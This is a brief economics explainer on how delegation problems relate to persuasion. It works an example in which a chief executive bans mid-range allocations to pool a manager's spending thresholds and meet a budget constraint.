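In a delegation problem, the agent knows the state and the designer chooses the action. For example, a division manager knows how much money ω the division needs, and a chief executive commits to an allocation for each amount the manager might report. Candogan and Strack note that earlier work showed such problems are closely related to persuasion.

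Suppose the manager wants an allocation as close to ω as possible, and the chief executive allows amounts from 0 to 1 but bans those between 0.1 and 0.9. The manager then takes 0.1 if ω is between 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.9 if ω is between 0.5 and 0.9. Without the ban, the manager would spend the dollar at a fraction *x* of the maximum only if ω were above *x*. With the ban, every dollar between 0.1 and 0.9 has the same threshold, 0.5, which is the average of the thresholds it replaces. A ban therefore pools thresholds in the same way that a message pools states.

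In persuasion, the distribution must be a mean-preserving contraction because of what signals can do, and the side constraints come from honesty. In delegation, the manager's honesty requires the contraction, and a limit on average spending is a side constraint. If the density of ω is 2(1 − ω), the ban reduces average spending from 0.333 to 0.291, which could be enough to meet a budget. With a single budget constraint, the chief executive needs at most three thresholds in each pooling interval.
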